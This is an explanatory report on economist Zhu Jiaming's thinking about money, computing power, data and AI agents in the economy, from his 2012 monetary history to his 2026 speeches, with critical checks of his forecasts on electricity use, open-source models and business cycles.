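# Zhu Jiaming on AI, computing power and data in the transformation of the economy

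## Zhu Jiaming's work on money and the digital economy before ChatGPT

Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明) is a Chinese economist who took part in the reform debates of the 1980s and has written and spoken widely about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. He is interested in how AI affects an economy, from the inputs it consumes to the money that pays for them. He developed much of his reasoning before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, first in his work on the history of Chinese money and then in his work on digital currency and blockchain, the shared digital ledger that records who owns each bitcoin.

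In September 1984, when rural reform was well under way and urban reform had barely started, a group of young and middle-aged economists met at Moganshan, a mountain in Zhejiang province, to discuss what should come next. The newspaper interviewer Zhang (2026), in *做投资的都该醒醒了！对话知名经济学家朱嘉明*, names Zhu as the initiator of that meeting. Zhu later worked for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and taught in Vienna and Taiwan, according to the author's note to his essay on forty-five years of Chinese reform, *中國經濟改革四十五年的思考札記* (Zhu, 2023). He argues in the essay that the reform is over as a historical event, and offers 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization, as one possible end date. He now chairs the academic and technical committee of a digital-finance research institute in Hengqin, a development zone next to Macau. Zhang dates Zhu's turn to blockchain and the digital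 economy to around 2010, and also credits him with a series of accurate forecasts, but cites no texts for them. Zhu's dated speeches are a better guide to what he foresaw, and the forecasts in them have a mixed record.

### The basic terms

A factor of production is an input used to make goods and services, traditionally land, labour or capital. Capital here means machines and buildings, but Zhu often uses the word for money available to invest, and some of his arguments depend on the difference. Computing power (算力) is the capacity of chips and data centres to perform calculations, which a firm can buy or rent like any other input. Treating data as a factor (数据要素) means holding that people can own, price and trade it. The digital economy (数字经济) is economic activity that runs on digital information and networks.

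Zhu adds three terms of his own. The idea economy (观念经济) is activity whose main product is ideas. The intelligent economy (智能经济) follows the digital economy, and in it AI is both an input and a producer. Surplus capital (过剩资本) is a state in which the money available for investment exceeds what projects need.

A large model (大模型) is an AI model with a very large number of parameters, which are numbers adjusted as developers train the model on very large amounts of data. It reads and produces text in small units called tokens, and providers often charge by the token. These differ from blockchain tokens, which are digital certificates that people own and trade. The scaling law is the observation that a model's prediction error falls predictably as computing power, data and parameters grow, which gives developers a reason to keep increasing all three. An AI agent uses tools to carry out multi-step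 tasks by itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work, and Zhu holds that its era began in 2026.

### Too much money, in the wrong places

Zhu wrote about money long before he wrote about computing. Zhu (2012), *从自由到垄断* ("from freedom to monopoly"), covers two thousand years of Chinese monetary history in two volumes and ends with worries about the future. By then, China had the world's highest ratio of M2 (roughly, cash plus bank deposits) to national output. Zhu attributed this to a loop in which fast growth needed exports, exports brought in foreign currency, growing foreign reserves led to more money at home, and prices rose. Chinese factories already had more capacity than they could use, so the extra money flowed into services and finance, or abroad, and manufacturing lost the funds it needed for new technology.

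The money was also poorly distributed. State-owned firms had more capital than they could use, while private firms had too little. Official interest rates were low, but private loans carried ruinous rates. Zhu saw the 2011 loan crisis in Wenzhou, a city in eastern China, as the result. He put much of the blame on an alliance of government, banks and state-owned firms, and wanted finance freed from it.

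One passage outlines the later argument about surplus capital, though it does not discuss technology. Zhu wrote that before the 2008 crisis the world had ample capital and too much saving, long-term interest rates fell, and asset price bubbles formed. He did not expect these conditions to last, and he listed the coming end of the era of cheap capital among the reasons to doubt China's growth.

### Digital money and the interest rate

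Eight years later he argued nearly the reverse. On 27 March 2020, early in the pandemic, he told an online seminar that digital currency would bring an age of zero and negative interest rates in which capital was no longer scarce (Zhu, 2020, *Digital currency has become an indispensable factor in understanding the modern economy*).

He criticized the IS-LM model, which the British economist John Hicks built in the 1930s from Keynes's theory and which students still learn. The model's first curve, S(Y) = I(r), shows the combinations of national income Y and interest rate r at which saving equals investment. Investment depends on the interest rate because a lower rate makes more projects worth funding. The second curve, M/P = L(Y, r), shows the combinations at which people want to hold exactly the money that exists, where M is the money supply and P is the price level. The curves cross at one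 income and one interest rate. When a central bank raises M, the interest rate falls, and investment and income rise.

Zhu thought digital money would make the interest rate useless. He reasoned that because anyone can issue a currency on a blockchain at almost no cost, the supply is in theory unlimited, and the cost of money that might become capital tends towards zero. Once capital costs nothing, it is no longer scarce, and an interest rate is not needed to ration it. He concluded that public investment would play a larger role, traditional companies would decline in favour of smaller enterprises, and self-employment, cooperatives and sharing would gradually become the norm in the labour market. He cautioned that digital currency was still small and that it would be premature to attribute all these changes to it.

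Zhu's argument is weakest where it moves from money to capital. Cheap money does not by itself produce machines, electricity or engineers, and if everybody can issue a currency, most currencies will probably be worth very little. Bitcoin, Zhu's example, is capped at 21 million coins, and many holders value it for that limit. His forecast about interest rates also soon proved wrong, as the US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 per cent in 2023. His observation that loose monetary policy since 2008 had done less and less to stimulate the economy is more convincing, but it can be explained without digital currency. By December 2026 he was again describing scarcity, in computing power, energy, talent and ideas, according to *经济学家朱嘉明：过剩资本是智能经济的根本推动力* (Zhang, 2026), which reports on a speech about surplus capital.

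### Data and technology take over from land and factories

In *Industrial Capital · Financial Capital · Technological Capital*, a lecture to an academic salon in Boston and Beijing, Zhu offers an answer to where plentiful money goes. He divides the history of capitalism into three overlapping stages and compares them feature by feature. The published text gives the date as 11 April without a year, but a reference to the past twenty years of the century suggests about 2021.

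| | Industrial capital | Financial capital | Technological capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1760s to about the First World War | mid-1870s to the 2000s | since the Second World War, faster since the 1970s |
| Factors of production | capital, land, labour | information, big data, knowledge | information, big data, knowledge |
| Main actors | factory owners, entrepreneurs, workers | bankers, fund managers, small investors | scientists and inventors |
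| Typical organisation | workshop, factory, company | bank, insurer, fund | technology company's platform |
| Return | profit, fairly soon and easy to calculate | interest and volatile share prices | slower still, and hard to quantify |
| Form of monopoly | cartel, syndicate, trust | industrial group with a financial arm | conglomerate |

The last row fits poorly with Zhu's 2020 speech. It lists the conglomerate as the typical monopoly of that stage of capitalism, whereas in the speech Zhu expects small enterprises to triumph. He does not reconcile the two.

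Zhu starts his account of money with a puzzle that many economists shared at the time, why consumer prices had stayed fairly stable for some twenty years while M2 kept growing. He argues that the money went first into assets such as shares and property, and then into technology, "the largest black hole for absorbing money". He gives no figures for how much went into each, and there are rival explanations, the simplest being that households and firms held the new money instead of spending it. Whatever absorbed the money did not hold prices down indefinitely. US consumer prices rose by about 9 per cent in the year to June 2022, after rapid money creation during the pandemic. Still, the lecture supplies what the 2012 book lacked, a destination for excess money other than bubbles, and Zhu has built on this idea ever since.

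In this account, business cycles grow longer. Zhu thought the four-year Kitchin cycle, which economists link to firms' stocks of unsold goods, had become too short to describe an economy that runs on technology. Analysts would need the Kuznets cycle of fifteen to twenty-five years or the Kondratieff wave of around fifty, and the boundaries between boom and slump would blur. The text supports his reputation for rethinking the cycle early, although it is not firmly dated. It attributes these changes to technology and finance in general, and AI is only one of the technical revolutions it lists.

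In the lecture, Zhu treated computing power as a danger. He said the growth of data had created an industry to store and process it, and that this industry's almost unlimited demand for energy conflicted with governments' promises to become carbon neutral. He asked whether a big data crisis might set off a wider economic crisis. He also expected technological capitalism to raise unemployment in older industries and shrink the middle class.

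Zhu lists data as a factor of production but says very little else about it, and he was not early in listing it. In 2016 the G20 countries had defined the digital economy as activity that uses digitised knowledge and information as a key factor of production. In October 2019 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for markets to reward labour, capital, land, knowledge, technology, management and data according to their contribution, the first time it had included data among the factors. In December 2022 the Party and the government issued basic rules for data, meant to turn this principle into a working market, and a National Data Bureau opened in October 2023. Wu and Wang (2024), in *数据生产要素的基础理论构建*, trace this sequence and explain why such a market is hard to build. Many firms can use the same data at once without wearing it out, which is a reason to share it widely. But the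 law often leaves open whether a customer's data belongs to the customer or to the company, and a firm with clear title may prefer to keep its data to itself. A data exchange in Guizhou province had to move to state ownership in 2021 because traders had not trusted it under mixed ownership.

The same literature gives reason to doubt Zhu's claim that the theory of marginal utility, which values a good by what one more unit of it is worth, had "completely failed" in the technology industry. Wu and Wang describe a growth model by the economists Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp in which each additional unit of data brings a rising return while a firm or economy has little data, and a falling return once it has a lot. This is ordinary marginal analysis, and it works well for data.

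### Scarcity moves to the imagination

Zhu's fullest statement on scarcity before 2023 concerns non-fungible tokens, or NFTs. An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain that marks someone as the owner of a particular item, usually a digital picture. Zhu spoke about NFTs in March 2022, in *Digital Economy and the Era of Non-Homogeneity* (Zhu, 2022), a few months after more than 20,000 buyers had paid a total of $91.8 million for *The Merge*, a work by the digital artist Murat Pak.

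Zhu thought it misleading to explain such prices by scarcity, as most commentators did because each NFT is one of a kind. Industry had needed standard goods, because only standard goods are cheap to make in bulk, and economics developed around measuring them. Digital tools let anyone with a phone make distinct things from abundant material that people can reproduce endlessly. Textbook economics assumes scarce resources, so in his view it describes this activity badly. Any scarcity in NFTs was limited to individual pieces or to the market's early days.

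He also reversed the usual order of demand and supply, arguing that a new kind of product can create a want that nobody had expressed. A Hollywood film, for example, creates its own audience. This claim is different from, and more modest than, Say's law, the doctrine that production generates the income with which people buy what others produce. Zhu's idea is plausible for films, but it does not account for how many new products fail to find an audience, and an investor who relies on it can justify almost any outlay. In 2026 Zhu told Zhang that AI, too, is an industry in which supply creates demand.

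The NFT market collapsed within months of the speech. Zhu had hedged, saying that speculators were manipulating some prices and that buyers would tire of most NFTs. He argued that human imagination is more limited than people suppose and that, as the appetite for novelty grows, most products stop surprising anyone. This argument undercuts his talk of abundance, because it implies that good ideas for pictures remain scarce even if pictures themselves are endless.

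In 2020 Zhu listed the idea economy, translated there as the "conceptual economy", with the digital and information economies among the growing branches of activity outside the production of material goods, but he did not define it. He came closest to explaining it in these speeches in 2022, when he suggested that an idea, a concept or a discovery could drive a whole industry, that even a scientific theorem could become an NFT, and that the value of such things would lie in the imagination and creativity they contain. As economics this is thin, because he gives no unit for measuring imagination and no rule for telling the idea economy apart from publishing, research or design, which statisticians already count. A theorem also fits the scheme poorly, because anyone can use it once it is public, whoever holds the token.

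## Computing power and data in Zhu's account of large models, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Zhu published a long essay, *人工智能大模型* ("Large AI models"; Zhu, 2023), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀). The essay is mostly a history of the technology, and Zhu mentions effects on the economy only in passing. But he now describes computing power as one of the basic ingredients of AI, whereas he had earlier treated it mainly as an industry with dangerously high energy use.

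### Three ingredients, four layers

Zhu divides AI research since the Dartmouth College conference of 1956 into three schools. The symbolic school had computers reason by applying rules to symbols. The connectionist school built neural networks, webs of simple computing units loosely modelled on brain cells, and let them learn from examples. The behavioural school worked on machines that sense their surroundings and react. Zhu argues that all three share the same core elements (核心要素): algorithms (step-by-step methods of calculation), computing power and data.

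This overstates what the schools had in common. Experts wrote the rules of symbolic programs by hand, and such programs could work with very little data. Zhu himself mentions data, as the material of learning, only when he discusses the connectionists. The claim fits large models much better. By his figures, OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many, and developers needed correspondingly more text and chips to train them.

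The kind of data also changed, from the labelled, structured data in a single field that trained what Zhu calls AI 1.0 to the raw text that trains AI 2.0, such as Wikipedia, books and news articles. An AI 2.0 model predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters according to the error. Zhu does not spell out the economics, but labelling data takes a lot of paid labour, whereas developers can cheaply collect raw text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. Some labour is still needed later, when people rate the model's answers to guide further training.

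Zhu then sorts the industry into four layers. The bottom layer is hardware, meaning cloud services and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The second is software for spreading the work over many machines, along with data tools and libraries of models. The third is the models, both open-source and closed, and the top layer is applications. Zhu labels the model layer "MaaS" and expands this as "mobility as a service", a term from transport. It should be "model as a service", in which customers send requests to a model on the provider's machines and pay for what they use. Most firms that use AI this way own neither the model nor the chips and rent both at a single price per token.

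Computing had become cheaper for decades as the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Zhu thought the law was nearing its physical limits because of power consumption, memory and quantum effects at very small sizes. He thought engineers could prolong the law by solving the technical problems, extend it to new machines such as quantum computers, or get round it, for example by assembling a processor from several small chips.

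His own example points to a simpler option, buying more chips. Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores. By the end of June 2026, China alone had 52 sites with at least 10,000 AI chips each, according to Ma Mingze (2026), in *对话阿里云全球数据中心总经理王朝阳*, an interview with the head of Alibaba Cloud's data centres. Ma says Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. If computing power grows mostly by adding machines, its supply depends on who is willing to pay for them.

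### What it means to call them factors

The Chinese word 要素 means "element", but it also means "factor" in "factor of production" (生产要素), so a reader can move from a point about engineering to one about economics without noticing. Zhu does not spell out the economic version in the essay. The formula below is an explanatory aid, not Zhu's own.

Economists often summarise an economy's output as

Y = A·F(K, L)

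where Y is output, K is physical capital and L is labour. F is the rule that turns these inputs into output, and A stands for technology, or whatever lets the same machines and workers produce more. Treating data and computing power as factors gives each its own place inside the brackets:

Y = A·F(K, L, D, C)

Here D is data and C is computing power. More of either would raise output even if everything else stayed the same, and its owner could earn income from it, as a landlord earns rent. Algorithms stay in A because they are methods.

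Data fits awkwardly into this formula. Suppose a firm doubles its output by building an exact copy of itself. It needs twice the machines, staff and computing power, but the copy can work from the same data. If doubling K, L and C is enough to double output, then doubling D as well must more than double it. The economist Paul Romer made this argument about ideas in 1990, and it creates a problem for markets. Take as an example

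Y = A·K^0.3·L^0.6·C^0.1·D^0.1

In a formula of this type, each factor's exponent is the share of output its owner would receive if every unit of the factor were paid what the last unit adds. The exponents sum to 1.1, so paying every owner at this rate would take 110 per cent of output. At least one group must therefore receive less, and it may be the people who supply the data. Most of those who wrote the web pages used to train large models have received nothing.

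Computing power raises a different difficulty, which is double counting. Two users cannot use the same part of a chip at the same time, so in this respect computing power is more like a lathe than a database. Other industries also produce it. Chips, servers and data centres are machines and buildings, which K already includes. If a country has capital worth 100, of which 10 is computing equipment, entering K = 100 and C = 10 counts the equipment twice, so K should be 90. Giving computing power its own letter is still useful in practice, because the stock of this equipment grows and wears out at a different pace from other capital. Ma calls the depreciation periods of the current building boom the shortest ever.

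A firm that rents computing power buys it as it buys electricity, and statisticians subtract both bills from its sales when they work out what it adds to national output. Zhang reports that Zhu himself has since made the comparison with electricity, describing computing power in his December 2026 speech as infrastructure on a par with electricity and transport, with no obvious ceiling on demand. In *Computing power a strategic resource in AI era*, Shen (2026), the chief economist of the online retailer JD.com, likens it to water or electricity and describes a severe worldwide shortage, attributing this partly to chip production and power grids but mostly to demand. The comparison is a good one, but it counts against calling computing power a factor of production, because textbooks do not list electricity beside land and labour even though modern economies cannot run without it.

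### Feng Ke's three factors

In *数据、算法、算力要素赋能智能经济的理论逻辑与实践路径*, the Peking University economist Feng Ke (2026) argues explicitly for what Zhu leaves implicit, that data, algorithms and computing power are three new factors of production. Data carries knowledge of how things are, algorithms carry knowledge of how to do things, and computing power is the physical equipment that puts both to work. Computing power takes heavy investment to build, but its unit cost falls at large scale, and a few technology giants dominate the world market.

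Feng also treats data sharing more carefully than Zhu does, limiting it in a footnote mainly to anonymised public data and data common to an industry. Private data remains usable after a stranger has seen it, but it may have lost value, or the person it describes may have been harmed.

Feng is less convincing on returns. The paper credits data and computing power with breaking the rule that each additional unit of an input adds less than the one before, but being able to share data does not break this rule. In the example above, doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, yet each further 1 per cent of data raises output by only about 0.1 per cent. Feng says that the three factors rebuild the production function but never writes the new function down, which makes this confusion easy to miss. Counting algorithms as a factor is also a problem because it removes much of what A stood for.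 And since a better algorithm can do the same job on fewer chips, it is hard to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of computing power.

The market for data is also small for a major factor of production. Feng cites a figure of 160 billion yuan for China's tradable data in 2025, with less than a fifth of trading on official exchanges. By Ma's count, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone announced capital spending of about 950 billion yuan for 2026. The two figures measure different things, but firms clearly spend far more on machines than on buying data.

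In *算力经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, arrange the factors of production differently. They place data beside technology, capital and labour, and argue that computing power raises output by helping all four work better together. To estimate the effect, they used data for 336 Chinese cities from 2017 to 2022. Holding population, fixed investment, trade and several other variables constant, they found that 1 per cent more computing capacity was associated with 0.0426 per cent more GDP. Feng cites a bolder estimate, that each yuan put into computing power brings three to four yuan of GDP.

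Even the Academy's cautious-looking estimate is hard to believe when applied to the present boom. According to Ma, China's AI computing capacity grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026. If all computing capacity had grown at that rate, the estimate would imply about 4.4 per cent more GDP, which is most of a normal year's growth in China. The estimate is this high probably in part because prosperous cities attract data centres, so some of the effect runs from GDP to computing power. The Academy's own researchers concluded that in poorer cities the gain did not make up for the money spent.

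### Fifteen per cent of the world's electricity

Zhu's most precise forecast in the essay, and the easiest to check, is that AI would use 15 per cent of the world's electricity by 2025. He based this on the claim that AI already accounted for about 3 per cent of the world's energy consumption. In a footnote he cites a newspaper column and a social media post whose headline predicted that AI would take half the world's electricity by 2030.

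The forecast was too high by a factor of about ten, and probably more. The Academy quotes the International Energy Agency as saying that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use 945 by 2030. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The world generates around 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so data centres took roughly 1.4 per cent, and AI accounted for only part of that. At the growth rate implied by the agency's projection, data centres would have used about 475 terawatt-hours in 2025. The forecast fifteen per cent would have been about 4,500, enough to run more than 500 one-gigawatt data centres continuously for a year.

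The starting figure was also too high. Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy that the world's consumers use, so even in 2024 all data centres together used around 0.3 per cent of that energy. Zhu also switched from a share of energy to a share of electricity without explanation. The picture in China was similar. The Academy estimates that the country's computing centres used 1.68 per cent of its electricity in 2024, after growing by about 15 per cent a year.

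Zhu was nevertheless right to expect trouble over energy. The main difficulty has been getting enough power to particular sites in time, and the world total matters much less. Alibaba Cloud says it can now deliver a large data centre in under 100 days, using factory-assembled parts, but the head of its data centres told Ma's magazine, *Caijing*, that energy projects take longer than computing projects. Even in China, where electricity is plentiful, supply has begun to hold back sites that approach a gigawatt. Their demand also swings sharply, which strains a grid that must balance supply and demand at every moment. Zhu's advice in 2023 to look for sustainable energy and develop efficient models that run on low-power chips was sensible, and it did not depend on the 15 per cent figure.

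### Competing with open source

Zhu's other, more sweeping forecast was that anyone who competed with open-source large models was bound to fail. (Open-source here usually means that a developer publishes the model's parameters so that others can download, run and modify it.) He had some reason to be impressed by these models, since a wave of ChatGPT-like services followed the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023. But he offered no argument about costs or customers, and his diagram of the industry put open and closed models side by side in the same layer.

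Anthropic is a good test of the forecast because it sells access to closed models. In *追问洋流的方向*, a talk at Peking University in July 2026, An Xiaopeng (2026) puts its revenue at $400 million in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and its annual recurring revenue at more than $60 billion by June 2026. Recurring revenue projects current sales over a year, so the last figure is not directly comparable with the others, but none of the figures indicates failure. An was just as struck by OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that he said went through in three months what had taken the world's leading open-source projects thirty years. Zhu has dropped the forecast in practice. In December 2026 he described an AI ecosystem in which closed and open source coexist.

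His four layers help explain why. A free model still needs chips to run, and many customers would rather pay for a service than operate those chips themselves. They may also pay extra for a better model if mistakes are expensive. Publishing a model's parameters lowers the price of one layer, but it can increase spending on the hardware below by attracting users.

In the same sentence Zhu said that the data behind large models must be open source too. This is hard to reconcile with treating data as a factor of production that people own and trade, since nobody can charge much for what everyone may copy. Developers have mostly kept their training data private, including many who publish their models' parameters, which suggests that they think the data is worth protecting.

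### Who produces knowledge

The essay's most important claim for economics may come under the heading of a "knowledge revolution", where Zhu lists seven changes that large models bring to knowledge. The first is that humans no longer have a monopoly on producing it, because AI now produces knowledge too, both by itself and together with people.

In the formula above, knowledge belongs in A. Growth theory usually explains increases in A by the work of researchers building on what is already known:

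ΔA = G(R, A)

where ΔA is the new knowledge in a given year and R is the number of researchers. If Zhu is right, computing power has to be added:

ΔA = G(R, C, A)

Again, this formula is an aid, not Zhu's notation. It shows why this claim is much larger than the claim that computing power is a factor. In the first formula, computing power helps to make this year's goods, while here it also improves the methods for making goods in every later year, and some of the additional output can pay for more computing power.

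Another of the seven changes concerns tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot easily put into words. Zhu thought AI would learn it easily. An experienced worker's feel for a machine or a customer has traditionally been part of L, and the firm lost it when the worker left. A model that learned it from recorded examples would let the firm keep and copy it. But Zhu gives no cases of this, and plenty of tacit skill leaves no record to learn from.

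In 2023 there was little evidence that AI could produce knowledge. Zhu did not distinguish producing text from producing knowledge, and he warned in the same essay that models make things up and could mislead people making decisions. He thought a truly general large model was still a long way off. The evidence is much stronger now. His example in the December 2026 speech was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved it in November, in about 17 million lines of code that a computer has checked. The proof is new knowledge, though it may take a long time to raise anyone's output, if it ever does.

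Zhu expected human and artificial intelligence to exist side by side. In 2025 he titled a book *第三种存在：从通用智能到超级智能*, "the third existence: from general intelligence to superintelligence". If AI is a producer in its own right, it no longer fits neatly under K, D or C, and in some jobs it begins to look more like L.

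## AI agents as producers: Zhu in 2026 on business cycles, work and firms

In a September 2026 interview with Zhang for the newspaper *National Business Daily* (每日经济新闻), Zhu went well beyond his 2023 claim that AI produces knowledge. He said that AI agents lead the economy, that they will be the main contributors to labour productivity within three to five years, and that textbook business cycles have disappeared. He dated the change to 2008. He argued that in the eighteen years since the financial crisis, technical innovation has affected the economy more strongly and for longer than in any earlier period, first by making it digital and then intelligent.

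### What the statistics miss

Zhu began by complaining that economists still judge the economy with concepts and statistics from before 2008, and have no agreed standard for measuring what AI does to a firm or a country. This is partly right. China's statistics bureau already publishes growth figures for AI-related manufacturing, two of which Zhang put to Zhu in the same interview. But those figures cover the making of AI equipment, and the gains from using AI are much harder to count. If someone drafts a contract with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer, GDP falls by the lawyer's fee, even though that person still has a contract.

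Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, asked in an August 2026 essay why AI had done so little for growth apart from the spending on data centres. One possible answer, which Zhu also gives, is that the GDP system dates from just after the Second World War and may miss the benefits. Zhang's other two are that AI may matter less than steam or electricity did, which is the American economist Robert Gordon's view of recent technology, and that its gains may go to so few people and firms that most are no better off.

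Bad statistics cannot be the whole explanation, because a firm can tell whether an agent has paid for itself without GDP figures. In a KPMG survey cited by the state news agency Xinhua, 88 per cent of firms had built agents into their systems, but only 24 per cent had earned a return. Zhang Ming's essay has proved less accurate about what the models can do. He expected a wide gap between large models and the best human experts to persist, but three months later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

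### Have business cycles vanished?

Zhu claimed that the Kitchin, Juglar and Kuznets business cycles have all vanished since 2008 and that a cycle of technical innovation now dominates.

| Cycle | Usual length | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchin | 3 to 5 years | Firms overestimate sales, pile up stock, then cut orders until they have sold it |
| Juglar | 7 to 11 years | Firms buy machinery in the same good years, often on credit, then stop |
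| Kuznets | 15 to 25 years | Migration and population growth set off waves of building, which overshoot |

Many economists doubt that these cycles were ever so regular, and prefer to explain each recession by its own causes. Zhu went further, saying that the classic sequence of boom, crisis, recession and recovery had basically not occurred since 2008.

The United States had a brief recession from February to April 2020. Output fell by about 9 per cent in the first half of the year, and unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent to almost 15. A virus caused this recession, so it is poor evidence for or against any cycle. The euro-area recession, from late 2011 to early 2013, is harder to dismiss. Banks and governments in several countries had borrowed heavily, lenders lost confidence in them, governments cut spending, and unemployment rose to about 12 per cent. Zhu could call this a continuation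 of the 2008 crisis, but it was still a long recession.

China's property downturn is the hardest case for his argument to explain. Developers borrowed and built for two decades after the housing reform of 1998. Then sales of new buildings fell from about 1.8 billion square metres in 2021 to under 1 billion in 2024, and Evergrande and other large developers defaulted. In the interview, Zhu discussed property as part of a change in the make-up of the economy. He said that its share had been abnormally high and that it was good that newer industries were replacing it. That description also fits a Kuznets downswing. Moreover, eighteen years is too short to show that a cycle of fifteen to twenty-five years has disappeared.

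The shortest cycle, the inventory cycle, has not disappeared either, even in the chip industry, on which AI depends. Electronics firms over-ordered chips during the pandemic and spent 2022 and 2023 using up the stock, and world chip sales fell by about 8 per cent in 2023.

Zhu's reply to such cases is that many crises are now defused before they fully form, and that others never gather enough force to do much damage. He gave no examples, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 fits. US authorities guaranteed all its deposits within days, and no general banking crisis followed. However, on this account the credit belongs to governments and central banks, and if they keep having to stop crises, whatever causes the crises is still there. AI also came too late to explain the change, since American recessions had already become rarer by the 1990s and large models came into wide use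 only at the end of 2022.

Zhu gave the technology cycle no length or turning points, so nobody can yet check it against data. Other economists see more familiar cycles. Peng (2026), in *彭文生：AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧*, argues that property and credit have fed each other for decades, and that this is a main feature of the ups and downs of large economies. Cheng and Zhou (2026), in *程实：AI时代会如何到来*, describe the AI boom as a new cycle of capital spending that may raise energy and computing prices before it lowers any others. A rush to buy equipment that wears out quickly looks much like a Juglar upswing, though the main test of that comparison will come when firms have bought enough of it.

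Zhu has also changed his mind about business cycles without saying so. In the lecture on technological capital, from about 2021, he recommended the Kuznets cycle as a better guide than the Kitchin cycle. When Zhang asked whether counter-cyclical spending, infrastructure projects and special bonds still suited the AI age, he replied that most of the traditional tools still work but need redefining. This advice is sensible, but counter-cyclical policy only makes sense if business cycles still exist.

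### Agents on the staff

Zhu calls the present stage, in which AI agents lead the economy towards AGI, Industry 5.0. He expects AGI to open Industry 6.0 between 2029 and 2031. The European Commission uses "Industry 5.0" differently, to mean manufacturing designed around workers' wellbeing.

Agents are improving fast enough to make the forecast plausible. According to Zhang, Zhu said in his December speech that the tasks leading models can complete alone had lengthened from several hours to about 40 in little more than a year. Xinhua cites survey data in which the share of Chinese firms using agents rose from 17.3 per cent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 per cent in the first half of 2026. It also describes a site in Nanjing where the telecoms company ZTE runs more than 80 "digital employees". One of them rearranges the warehouse at night so that the parts needed for the next day's orders are close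 at hand. A ZTE vice-president said this had cut the distance travelled to pick parts from more than 400 kilometres a month to 160.

Cheng and Zhou explain why such gains may add up slowly. They draw on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which one weak step can spoil the value of all the others. If making a product takes ten steps of an hour each and agents learn to do eight of them instantly, the job still takes two hours. The weak links they list are power and chips, firms that add AI to old procedures without redesigning them, the need for human judgement, and the law. Providing enough power and chips takes money and time, but the other three problems may take longer to resolve than Zhu's three to five years.

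It is also unclear how anyone would check the forecast. Labour productivity is output per hour of human work. An agent that takes over some of the work raises it, but statisticians record the agent as capital or a purchased service, like the firm's other software. Zhu proposed no alternative measure. He said that agents lack the material needs of "carbon-based" people, so consumption indices can no longer be used to measure them. Those indices were never meant to measure producers, though, and other machines don't consume goods either. The remark matters more for its bearing on spending, since a worker spends most of a wage and an agent that replaces the worker spends nothing.

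Zhu expects the whole model of the industrial-age firm to change. Managers, he says, will have to manage AI technology first, and then what he calls a community of machines and people. The *2026 Employment Relations Trends Report* (2026雇佣关系趋势报告), as cited by the *Economic Information Daily*, found that 59.7 per cent of the Chinese firms it surveyed used digital employees to some extent, and 13.4 per cent had formally put them on the staff with performance targets. A target for an agent is closer to a quality check, since it does not work through pay and promotion as it does for a person.

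Responsibility and ownership are harder questions. In the same survey, 51.3 per cent of firms had vague rules, or none, on who owns what AI produces at work, and 60.9 per cent of employees wanted people to lead decisions while AI assisted. Zhu said little about either question. He also did not return to his 2020 forecast that small enterprises would prevail, though agents might help bring that about if they let a few people do the work of a large office.

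### The token economy

Zhu argued that the line between production and consumption is blurring. He said that in the token economy, producing knowledge with tokens and consuming tokens are the same activity. He also pointed to the many hours people now spend on screens, including time with AI products such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao.

Chinese officials use "token economy" in a plainer sense, for an economy in which people can measure and trade computing activity by the token. China used 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024, according to Wang (2026). The Star's *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (2026) gives later figures from Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Bureau. Daily use was just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025, 100 trillion by the end of that year and 140 trillion by March 2026, which is 1,400 times the figure for the start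 of 2024.

Useful work has grown much less than that. An agent uses tokens each time it reads, plans, writes, checks or tries again, so a token count measures what goes into the work as much as what comes out. Wang notes that one agent session on a complex software project can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as an ordinary conversation. If every user had moved from conversations to sessions that used a hundred times as many tokens, the 1,400-fold rise would mean only 14 times as many sessions as there had been conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since many people still only chat.

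The same figures do support Zhu in one respect. The Star reports that in 2025, for the first time, Chinese developers and users put more data through finished models than into training them. Finished models accounted for 101.34 of the 199.48 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Models have therefore moved from the laboratory into use, and Zhu's forecast about agents as producers depends on that move.

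The merging of production and consumption is less new than Zhu suggests. A barber produces a haircut at the moment the customer consumes it. National accounts classify tokens, like electricity, by who bought them and for what purpose. Tokens are an input when a software company buys them to write a program, and final consumption when a teenager buys them to write jokes. This method fails mainly when people use AI at home to make something they would once have bought, as with the chatbot contract. Zhu's complaint about statistics is strongest here, because the household is then a producer.

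### Who will buy the output?

Zhang asked Zhu about the growth in production of AI-related electronic components and equipment (24.7 per cent) and smart devices (15.1 per cent) in July 2026. Retail sales had grown by only 0.6 per cent. The contrast is stark, although the figures are not strictly comparable, because production differs from sales and much of the equipment goes to firms or abroad.

Zhu gave two reasons for weak spending. The first was that jobs had not kept pace with output. He thought GDP was probably growing faster than regular employment, which excludes gig and other flexible work. The second was that household incomes had not risen much, so families were cutting their budgets and expected little of the future. He nevertheless considered the weakness temporary, because nobody would hold back from spending once the wider economy improved. This reasoning is close to circular,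 since weak spending is a large part of the wider economy's problems. It also seems inconsistent with his first reason, because if agents are about to become the main source of productivity, output will keep growing faster than jobs.

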